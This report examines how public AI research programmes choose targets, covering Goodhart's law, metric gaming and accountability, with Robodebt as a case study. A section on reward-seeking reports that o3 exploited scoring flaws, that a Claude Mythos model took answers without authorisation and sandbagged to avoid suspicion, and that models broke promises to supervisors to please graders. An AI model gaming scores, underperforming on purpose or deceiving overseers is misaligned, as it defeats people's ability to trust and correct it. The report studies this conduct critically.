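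The argument is persuasive for AI because governments do not make the most capable models or the chips that run them. According to Google Cloud (2026), Google is giving Genesis teams access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and to AlphaEvolve, an agent that designs algorithms. Refusing such tools to stay independent would slow research that the public wants. Partners also know what is feasible. Electricity companies hold most of the data about the grid, and a chipmaker can warn officials that a target is physically impossible before they waste three years on it.

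Agencies have good reason to use AI companies' tools and listen to their advice, but less reason to let them choose the problems. Even advice can narrow the choice, so if every expert who says that lead pipes are "not suitable for AI" works for an AI company, the agency needs a second opinion.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

There is little direct evidence about what protects a research agenda, so most of the evidence has to come from other kinds of public decision, and some of the best concerns conflict-of-interest rules. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study covered about 15 years of votes on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. Experts with financial ties only to the company behind a drug voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those with no ties. Experts with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. Companies may hire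 people who already like their products, so the money did not necessarily change any votes. Even so, the results suggest that an agency should worry most about advisers who depend on one company and can use people with wider industry experience.

The Department of Energy lists its conflict-of-interest policy for the Genesis call among the requirements that apply after it makes an award, when officials have already chosen the topics. A conflict-of-interest rule for the consortium's working groups would apply to an earlier decision, for instance by stopping a company from helping to design the tests for its own models.

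Fixed terms give programme managers less time to build a constituency, but they also make managers think about their next job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Fixed terms therefore probably work better with limits on which companies managers can join straight afterwards.

Competition between suppliers clearly reduces dependence on any one of them. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the defence company Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on a single AI supplier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*. The Department of Energy has said that products for Genesis will not be tied to one company's technology. Competition does much less to counter interests that all the suppliers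 share. Nvidia and AMD are rivals, but both gain if Genesis favours research that needs more chips.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, would let an agency keep working if a company withdrew its product or raised its price. The agency would still need chips, and might have to accept a less capable model. Public laboratories can also build their own models. Zhang reported that the department gave Argonne National Laboratory $30 million to lead work on scientific AI models. This is a useful start, but the sum is tiny compared with Nvidia's pledge.

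Publishing the options an agency rejected, with the names of those who argued for and against them, would make the test for capture much easier to apply. Nobody seems to have measured whether it also changes what agencies choose. ProMarket published a proposal to score agencies' decisions on a capture "index", with the caveats that no agreed measures exist and that unbiased auditors would be hard to find. Records are a more modest remedy and have already proved useful. More than 40 years after the dental programme began, Kearns and her colleagues reconstructed the sugar industry's role, which was possible only because a chemist who had advised the industry left his papers to a university. If the water agency published its rejected challenges each year, a family with lead pipes could find out within months whether a filter company had argued against replacing them.

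## How a target drifts from the problem it stands for

A water agency can choose its challenge honestly, without any company's influence, and still pay for filters that do little for the families who need them. Its metric, arsenic captured per dollar, may work well when an AI research agent compares a few familiar materials but become misleading when the agent searches a million.

### Goodhart's law

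In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it.

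*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways things can go wrong when a measure becomes a target. They often occur together.

| Mechanism | How it works | In the water example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest score usually combines real quality with lucky error | The winning material is good, but it also had a favourable test |
| Extremal | Very high scores come from conditions in which the metric no longer tracks the goal | A powder captures record amounts of arsenic but is so fine that water barely passes through it |
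| Causal | Someone raises the metric in a way that does not affect the goal | The laboratory negotiates a discount that households cannot get |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the metric | A manufacturer designs its material for test water that contains no phosphate |

Regressional error affects every imperfect metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who picks players by height alone. This coach will probably do better than one who picks at random but will miss the best players. Extremal failures are harder to foresee, because the metric may have worked in every case anyone has checked. Causal failures can happen even when planners understand the system well. If they build many windmills where the wind is strongest, the windmills can change the wind.

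The usual illustration of adversarial failure is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### What strong rewards do to unmeasured work

A target can also distort work it does not cover. Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that a fixed wage can be the better choice even when good measures exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

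In a simple version of their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker spends attention t₁ on the measured task and t₂ on the other, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. If the employer pays a bonus of b for each unit of measured work, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

If the bonus b is zero, the worker does not mind how to divide a normal day, so the employer can ask for both tasks. With any bonus above zero, every hour on the unmeasured task costs the worker money, so the time spent on it, t₂, falls to zero. An employer who needs both tasks may therefore do best to pay no bonus. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure.

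An AI research agent has to choose how to use limited computing time and laboratory tests. If its reward depends only on arsenic capture, testing how long a cartridge lasts uses those resources without increasing the reward. Research teams face the same pressure. First-phase Genesis teams are judged on gains from AI, so they have little reason to work on parts of a problem where AI does not help.

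A fixed wage works for many people because they do the unmeasured parts of their jobs out of habit or pride. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a written instruction with no score attached. Whether the agent does the unmeasured work depends on what it learned in training.

### Picking the best of a million

One can calculate how much regressional error misleads an agency. Suppose each filter material has a true value V, and a laboratory test gives it a score of V + X, where X is random error unrelated to V. Let V and X each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

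The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For 100 draws this is about 2.5, so the expected top score is about 1.41 times that, or 3.5. Since V and X have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the winner's true value averages about 1.8.

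| Materials tested | Top score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | True value if the test were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching a million materials instead of 100 roughly doubles the overstatement. It also roughly doubles the top-scoring material's true value, so the extra search is still worthwhile. The agency gets into trouble only if it treats the score as accurate, for instance by promising households the performance measured in the laboratory.

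Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The optimizer's curse*. In one of their examples, reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*, someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero, yet the best-looking one has an average estimate of 0.85. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to discount estimates before comparing them. In the filter example, every score should be halved. The same material would still win, because every test is equally noisy. But if one material has had a single test and another has had ten, the first needs a larger discount and may lose its lead.

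### When more searching removes the gain

The calculation assumes that large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Suppose instead that one test in 1,000 goes badly wrong, perhaps because of a contaminated sample, and produces a false score higher than any valid one. Suppose also that these false scores vary far more than the materials do.

With 100 materials, there is about a 90% chance that no test goes wrong, and the expected true value of the winner is still about 1.6. With a million, about 1,000 tests go wrong, and the material with the largest error gets the top score. Its expected true value is about 0, the same as if the agency had picked a material at random.

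Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when candidates are selected by a score whose error is independent of their true value. They proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the minimum score eventually brings the selected candidates' expected true value back to the average for all candidates. If large errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

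Optimising a metric further can become useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law. They suggest a rough limit on selection when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. If the metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. Selecting only the top 1% safely would need a correlation of about 0.99995, which few measures of health, poverty or safe water could reach.

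It is hard to know in advance which kind of error a research metric has. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. One critic, in a discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier account of this work, objects that proxies usually fail because they behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, and that this does not resemble random noise.

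The same discussion gives an example where relying on light tails fails. Suppose a test measures very good and very bad filters exactly but is noisy for ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary filters with lucky tests, because large errors are more common than excellent filters. This happens even though the test sounds better than one that is noisy for every filter.

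Research agents make these problems worse, partly because they can examine so many candidates and partly because they learn from the scores. If a flaw in a computer simulation affects one material in a billion, a random sample of a million materials would probably miss it. An agent that keeps moving towards higher scores could find an affected material and then propose hundreds of similar ones. Physical tests would expose the mistake, but the agency can afford only a few, and it might use all of its test sites on materials affected by the same flaw.

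### Numbers in the Genesis challenges

Few of the Genesis Mission's original 26 challenges have numerical targets. The Department of Energy wants AI to make decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. For nuclear power, it wants schedules to move at least twice as fast and operating costs to fall by more than half. It gives no baseline, deadline or method of measurement for any of these figures.

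An AI system could meet the grid's speed target by cutting the time it takes to assess an application to connect a new power plant from two months to one day. But if each plant then waits four years for a transformer and a new power line, customers get its electricity only slightly sooner.

The cost target depends on whose costs the department counts. Suppose factories and data centres use 60% of a region's electricity, households use the rest, and everyone pays 10 cents per unit. The price for industry then falls to 8 cents and the price for households rises to 10.5 cents. The average price is now 9 cents, so the programme has hit its 10% target while every household pays more per unit. Average reliability can likewise improve while some people's supply gets worse, for example if power cuts get much shorter in cities and slightly longer in the countryside.

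The nuclear challenge is meant to deliver energy that is "Faster, Safer, Cheaper" but has targets only for speed and cost. This is the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about, and here safety is the work that earns no reward. A plant operator could cut costs for several years by postponing maintenance, and the savings would appear long before the damage. Safety regulators can limit this danger, as long as nobody weakens their rules to meet the schedule.

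The cost target could also miss its purpose in a less alarming way, because it covers only a plant's operating cost. Suppose construction accounts for 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity and operation for 30%. Halving the operating cost would reduce the total by 15%. But if the automated systems that reduced staffing also raised the construction cost by 25%, the electricity would cost more than before.

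Officials could prevent most of these results by specifying the customers, the costs and the starting point. Even as the targets are now written, an outsider can see what they leave out.

### AI systems that aim at the score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes adversarial failures as unlikely in its experiments because the models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It warns that later models might be.

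In June 2025 the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write faster code. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that. o3 exploited scoring flaws far less often on METR's more general tasks, and METR suspected this was because o3 could not see the whole scoring program in those tasks.

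*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a more elaborate case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Such cases leave open whether a model is following a narrow trick or is generally trying to please whatever scores it. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed an experiment to separate the two:

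1. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents written to look like ordinary articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a coding task that required an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. Neither copy could finish the task without breaking the promise.
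3. They compared how often each copy broke its promise. A model that follows its developer's wishes should break it less when the developer wants honesty. A model that follows the grader should do the opposite.

They repeated this with early and late versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
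|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The researchers also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained to exploit scoring. On a harmless question of coding style, that version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

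The experiment is limited because the public version of o3 had safety training that these versions lacked, and because the documents gave the models unusually explicit beliefs about a conflict. But safety training may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants can look the same in training as one that shares its developer's aims.

A public agency runs the greatest risk if it trains an agent further on the agency's own metric. It might instruct the agent to provide safe water in every household but reward it in training for capturing arsenic in the laboratory. Højmark and colleagues created this kind of conflict, and the late version of o3 usually pursued the reward over the instructions.

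### More papers on fewer topics

The Genesis Mission's broadest aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways to measure research productivity, and these measures do not rise and fall together. The number of papers per researcher has risen sharply, citations have shifted towards AI-assisted work, and experiments show that AI helps people with writing and coding. Measures of novelty and breakthroughs show no comparable gains, although much of that evidence predates the research agents of 2026.

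The simplest way to claim success would be to count papers. In a 2025 study of 2.1 million preprints, reported by Castellacci and colleagues, Kusumegi and colleagues found that output per researcher had risen by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. The upper figure is close to a doubling. But they also found an influx of manuscripts with more complex language and weaker substance. In a separate audit of biomedical papers, researchers found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. The government could therefore double the number of papers while scientists spent more time working out which ones to trust.

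A target based on citation counts would have a different weakness. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in a 2026 *Nature* study, which Castellacci and colleagues summarise. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, and AI-assisted work had moved towards the areas with the most data.

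Scientists who take up AI early may have been more productive anyway, so the tools may not explain the whole difference in output. A narrowing of less than 5% is also modest. But a shift toward topics with more data matters to public agencies, because some of the problems they exist to solve, such as arsenic in untested private wells, have very little data. A productivity target would discourage a team from working on these problems, since the team could publish much sooner by reanalysing a large existing dataset. Gil's preference for problems with good data scaling laws also steers Genesis away from them.

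An agency could use cheaper research to cover a wider range of topics by asking AI agents to work on neglected ones, but a target for total output gives it no reason to do so.

### Why agencies still need numbers

Defenders of numerical targets reply that having none is worse. Without a number, an agency can describe any result as progress, and officials have more room to favour a familiar laboratory or company. Because the US government had promised an outcome and counted homeless people every year, the critics of its homelessness plan could argue that the plan had fallen short. A school that never tests reading may fail its weakest pupils for years before anyone notices.

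The filter calculation supports this reply. With 100 materials, the imperfect test finds a winner worth 1.8 on average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect test and 0 for choosing without a test. A metric that is half noise therefore provides about 70% of the benefit of a perfect one, if large errors are rare.

This is a strong argument for measuring results, but a weaker one for making everything depend on a single measure. Opponents of test-based pay for teachers did not need to oppose tests, because a school can use scores to find pupils who need help without using them to set salaries. Similarly, the water agency can use arsenic capture to discard thousands of hopeless materials without giving the contract to whichever material ranks first.

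### Making a metric harder to exploit

The most obvious remedy is to use several metrics. The agency could measure arsenic capture, flow rate, cartridge life and the price in the poorest districts. If officials combine these into a weighted average, an extremely good result on one can make up for a terrible result on another. Setting a minimum standard for each works better, because a powder that blocks the water then fails no matter how much arsenic it captures.

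Several measurements of the same quality help only if their errors differ. Suppose two AI models score each of a million materials and the agency averages their scores. If the models' errors are independent, the expected true value of the top-scoring material rises from 3.4 to 4.0, and the overstatement falls from 3.4 to 2.0. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the true value rises only to 3.5, and the overstatement is still 3.2. Castellacci and colleagues report that Song and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics between the errors of leading models from four companies. An agency that checks one company's model against two others may therefore learn little more than it would from one model.

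If the agency repeats the laboratory test on the winning material, the lucky error usually disappears, and a score of 6.9 falls to about 3.4 on average. But a repeat with the same test water will miss phosphate again. The agency should therefore hold back tests that resemble real use, such as tests on water from wells in several districts, so that the agent and its designers do not see them during the search. It should also limit how often it reports the results, since each report gives the team information it can use to fit the test.

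These tests are more reliable for the filter than for the agent, because a filter cannot detect a test and capture more arsenic in response. A model that tries to satisfy its grader may behave well whenever it detects signs of evaluation, so a good score does not show how it will behave unobserved. Evaluators can check an agent's materials with a held-back test, but they also need to inspect its records and block its access to the scoring program and the answers.

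Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions of this kind as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. They also suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another worker the rest. This division suits AI research well. An agent could search for materials that capture arsenic, while people whose pay does not depend on the score study installation, waste and what families will tolerate. Those people would need the power to reject the agent's top-scoring material, because otherwise the division would only make their work easier to ignore.

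Selecting less aggressively is cheaper than most of these remedies. If the agency can afford to install five materials in real wells, it could choose five different types from the top few hundred instead of the five with the highest scores. This would give up some expected performance if the errors are small and random, but would protect the agency if all the top scores came from one flaw in the simulation.

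Expiry dates force officials to decide whether to keep using a metric, and give companies and agents less time to learn its weaknesses. A model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which a commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes, gives some theoretical support for changing what a system optimises. In the model, a system that pursues only some of the things people value sacrifices the others. The outcome is much better if people can change the objective gradually as neglected things get worse. The model assumes that improving one thing always makes something else worse, which is often untrue. For example, a better filter material might be both cheaper and longer-lasting.

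Changing a metric has drawbacks too. Researchers can no longer compare results over time, and officials may be tempted to drop a measure just as it starts to show that their programme is failing. The water agency could reduce both problems by running the old and new tests together for a year and publishing both sets of results.

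## Who answers for a badly chosen target

By 2031 the water agency might halve the average cost of treating a litre of water while families with phosphate in their wells still drink arsenic. The agency could truthfully tell parliament that it had met its target. A family that asked who chose a laboratory test without phosphate might learn that the programme manager left in 2028 and that the chemist had only followed the manager's plan.

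### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as publicity that ends a career. People often use the word more loosely, to mean that an institution is open, fair or well run.

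Publishing programme plans, as ARIA does, is not enough to meet this definition of accountability, because readers of a website cannot make anyone answer them. Consultation is not enough either, because it happens before a decision. But officials who expect to be held accountable later may choose more carefully.

A forum also has to work out whom to question. Many people shape a policy, and they often leave before anyone sees the results. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes an organisation's conduct as the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the water agency's case, a minister promised to deal with arsenic, senior officials chose filters, a manager set the target, a chemist chose the test water and engineers wrote the AI agent's reward. Each could say that their own choice was reasonable given the one before.

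Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, which is simple but usually means taxpayers pay. It can blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the mistake. It can blame every member equally, which is rarely fair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest approach but depends on good records of who decided what.

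### Meeting a target and choosing it

An agency can answer for whether it met a target or for why it chose that target. Whether it met the target is much easier to check, because the target is the standard. If the target concerns the average cost of treating water, an auditor can compare the cost in 2031 with the cost at the start. To judge the choice, the auditor would have to ask why the agency measured average cost, which alternatives it considered and who objected.

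Research often fails, so a missed target may still have been a sensible gamble, and the water agency could meet a target that was badly chosen. A forum that punishes officials only for missing targets encourages them to choose easy ones. The European Commission can answer more comfortably for its promise to open 100 soil test sites than for its promise to make 75% of soils healthy, although the second was closer to what the public needed.

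The table applies Bovens's elements to the choice of a target in three programmes.

| Element | ARPA-E | Genesis Mission | Horizon Europe missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The programme manager who proposes the target and the director who approves it | The Energy Secretary | The European Commission |
| Main forum | The Energy Secretary and Congress | The president | The European Parliament, helped by the EU's auditors |
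| Explanation | Reports to Congress on projects, and a periodic roadmap for future choices | A yearly report on operations and results | Evaluations of progress and yearly accounts |
| Judgement | Congressional hearings and outside reviews | The president's own view | Parliamentary votes and audit reports |
| Possible consequences | Congress can cut the budget; the president can dismiss the director | The president can dismiss the Secretary; Congress can cut the budget | Parliament can refuse to approve the accounts or dismiss the whole Commission |

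All three programmes have a forum and possible consequences, but they mostly lack a duty to go back to a particular target and justify it. ARPA-E comes closest, because the law requires its director to give Congress a roadmap of the strategy that will guide its investments. But the roadmap covers future investments rather than past targets, and by the time a target turns out to have been a mistake, the manager who proposed it has probably left.

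### The yearly report on Genesis

Section 6 of the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched Genesis, requires the Energy Secretary to report to the president within a year and every year after that. The report goes through the president's science adviser and budget director. It must cover six subjects:

1. Whether the computing platform is working, and what it can do.
2. How far the national laboratories and other research partners share computing, data and facilities.
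3. Who uses the platform, including students, and what training they receive.
4. Research and "outcomes achieved", including measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes.
5. Partnerships with companies, and any technology that reaches the market.
6. Any further legal powers or help from other agencies that the mission needs.

The fourth subject, measurable advances, is the most useful because it covers results and not only activity. But the Secretary could fill that part of the report with publications and prototypes without showing that anyone's electricity had become cheaper or safer. The six subjects do not require him to explain why he chose these challenges over others. He must update the list every year, but the order does not require him to give reasons for the changes.

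The president is a poor forum for questioning the choice of challenges. He can dismiss the Secretary, so the arrangement counts as accountability under Bovens's definition. But the list is supposed to follow the president's own priorities, so he has little reason to ask whether those were wrong. The order does not require anyone to publish the report and creates no right that a member of the public could enforce in court.

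The first report was due by 24 November 2026. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, though the Secretary may have given one to the president privately. On the anniversary, the Department of Energy published a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It counts the projects funded, the 369 institutions involved, the partners' contributions and the challenges added to the list. One featured project aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours.

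These numbers measure effort and capacity. The department promised that the grid challenge would improve the cost and reliability of electricity by 10%, and running a billion simulations doesn't show whether customers are getting that improvement. One year is too soon to expect cheaper electricity, but the department should already be able to explain why it chose the target and how it will measure progress.

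Congress is a more independent forum. Gil told FedScoop that he has given details, demonstrations and technical help to committees in both chambers. This is useful, but he is asking for money and chose what to show. Congress can demand more through hearings, subpoenas and its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Individual members have much less power than a committee's majority, as Lofgren found while she waited for answers about the department's terminated grants.

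### What the EU's auditors can see

The European Court of Auditors is independent of the Commission and examines how the EU spends its money. It cannot punish anyone, but it reports to the public and to the European Parliament, which votes each year on whether to approve the Commission's handling of the budget.

The auditors have found that the EU sometimes lacks the measures it needs to account even for its performance. In 2024 they reported that the EU's spending on AI lacked performance indicators. In January 2026 they pointed out weaknesses in the proposed rules for the next Horizon Europe and the Competitiveness Fund, while governments and the Parliament could still change them. A month later they found few measurable targets in Europe's Beating Cancer Plan, a health programme separate from the cancer mission.

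The Commission could respond to the first two criticisms by adding numbers, but these might measure the wrong thing. Auditors have good reason to focus on whether a target is measurable. If they announced that dementia deserved a mission more than cancer, they would be making a political choice that nobody elected them to make. They could still check whether the Commission had compared the alternatives and recorded its reasons, which would give elected politicians something to judge.

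The European Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* includes an audit of Horizon Europe's governance, planned for 2027. It will examine who is responsible for what and how they make decisions, to find "bottlenecks or inefficiencies". That could make it much clearer who chooses the targets, but the auditors could mistake a committee that stops to hear objections for a bottleneck. They also planned to report in 2026 on whether Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, achieved its objectives. It ended in 2020, so many of the people who designed it will have moved on.

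EU politicians have faced severe consequences, but for a different kind of failure. The entire Commission resigned in 1999 after an inquiry into mismanagement and favouritism. Édith Cresson, the research commissioner and one of the central figures, had given a job to a personal acquaintance. The EU's highest court later ruled that she had breached her duties. The court had a clear standard for judging favouritism, but none exists for judging the choice of a poor research objective.

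### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated system that officials built around a savings goal. Two official inquiries have since worked out in unusual detail who made which decisions, so it is a useful case here even though it was not a research programme and its software did only simple arithmetic.

The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, wanted to recover overpayments. Its software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and it demanded repayment from anyone who could not disprove it.

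Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The yearly total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), staff had long used averages as a last resort, usually after looking for better evidence from employers and others. The new system skipped that search, which had protected people from bad estimates. Skipping it let the department plan 866,857 checks and promise savings of about A$1 billion.

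#### Who set the goal, and who objected

The department's officials proposed the scheme and its savings. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, authorised them to develop it. He took it to the cabinet's spending committee, which approved it on 25 March. Later governments expanded it.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) and the legal magazine LSJ describe how several people warned about the scheme before it began. The table adds later warnings.

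| Date | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An assistant director worried that nobody had tested the idea with lawyers, policy staff or outsiders | Her director agreed but felt he had no time |
| November 2014 | The Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy, received advice that averaging broke the law | Investigators found no evidence that it told the department designing the scheme at the time |
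| February 2015 | A briefing told Morrison that the law might need to change | The proposal that went to cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| Late 2016 | Critics publicly attacked the scheme's errors and questioned whether it was lawful | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it and accepted that it was lawful |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt | The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the scheme continued |
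| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the scheme broke the law | The government stopped using averages alone to claim debts |

The Ombudsman's investigation should have caught the problem. It failed partly because a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the investigators, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found. An oversight body that relies on the agency it is investigating for information can end up protecting that agency, and the scheme resumed with the Ombudsman's apparent approval.

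#### What the Royal Commission concluded

In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Government Response*. The commission criticised officials for taking so little interest in whether the scheme was lawful and for going so far to please ministers who wanted savings.

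The scheme also failed to save money. InQueensland (2023) reports the Royal Commission's finding that the government had eventually hoped to save A$4.7 billion. It saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In this report's terms, the savings target was misspecified, because a false debt counted towards it like a real one unless the person disproved it.

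The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Most of those about automation concern how a system treats people once it is running, for example whether they have a clear way to challenge a decision. Two others concern the target itself. Under these, officials who propose savings from checking welfare payments should document their assumptions and data and give both to the finance department to test. If officials had done this in 2015, someone might have asked how many of the expected debts were real.

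#### Who faced consequences

The government, and therefore taxpayers, paid the most. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Individuals faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. It reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it concluded that two retired officials, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled colleagues about whether the scheme would use averaging. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

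The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal warning had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that he was entitled to rely on his department's assurance that the proposal complied with the law. It noted that the scheme was one of 51 proposals he brought to a committee that met for hours at a time over several weeks. The committee's members worked from short summaries and seldom read the attached documents.

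The second inquiry was looking for corruption, so it had to examine what Morrison personally knew. That test is fair for deciding whether someone was dishonest, but too narrow for deciding who should answer for a policy. Ministers accept public responsibility for proposals they could not have checked line by line, and a parliament can judge them for those proposals without accusing them of lying.

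The corruption findings also concern what two officials told other people about the scheme, not the setting of a savings goal that depended on hundreds of thousands of unreliable estimates. The commission counted a rushed timetable and a senior manager's unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme as first costed among the causes of the corruption, but choosing an unrealistic goal is not itself corrupt.

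### When a research agent interprets the target

Robodebt's software applied a rule that officials had written, but a research agent may have to write part of the rule itself. If the water agency asks for an "affordable" filter, the agent might compare materials by purchase price and discard one that costs twice as much but lasts five times as long. Nobody would have decided to define affordability by purchase price, and nobody would know the agent had done so unless someone read its records.

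The agent can't answer for this choice in Bovens's sense. It can explain itself and respond to questions, but a fine or a dismissal wouldn't affect it as it would a person. Retraining the agent may fix the fault without making anyone answer for it. Its explanation may also be unreliable, as with the Claude Mythos model that submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion. People at the public agency would have to answer instead, perhaps along with the company that trained the model. Including the company spreads responsibility across more people, and as a private company it may treat its training methods as secret.

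Agents could also make investigations easier. The National Anti-Corruption Commission needed more than 40 witnesses and 35 days of hearings to establish what a few officials had known up to ten years earlier. An agency could record every instruction an agent receives and every option it discards. Investigators could then run the agent again with phosphate in the test water to see whether it would have picked a different filter, which they can't do with a meeting held in 2015. But they would need the same version of the model, which its supplier might have withdrawn.

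Auditors can check how the agent interpreted its objective if the agency keeps such records and the auditors know how to read them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended opening the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and giving a public body the power to audit them. For a research agent, an auditor would probably learn more from the instructions, rewards and records than from the model's code. Australia still has work to do even on simpler systems. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

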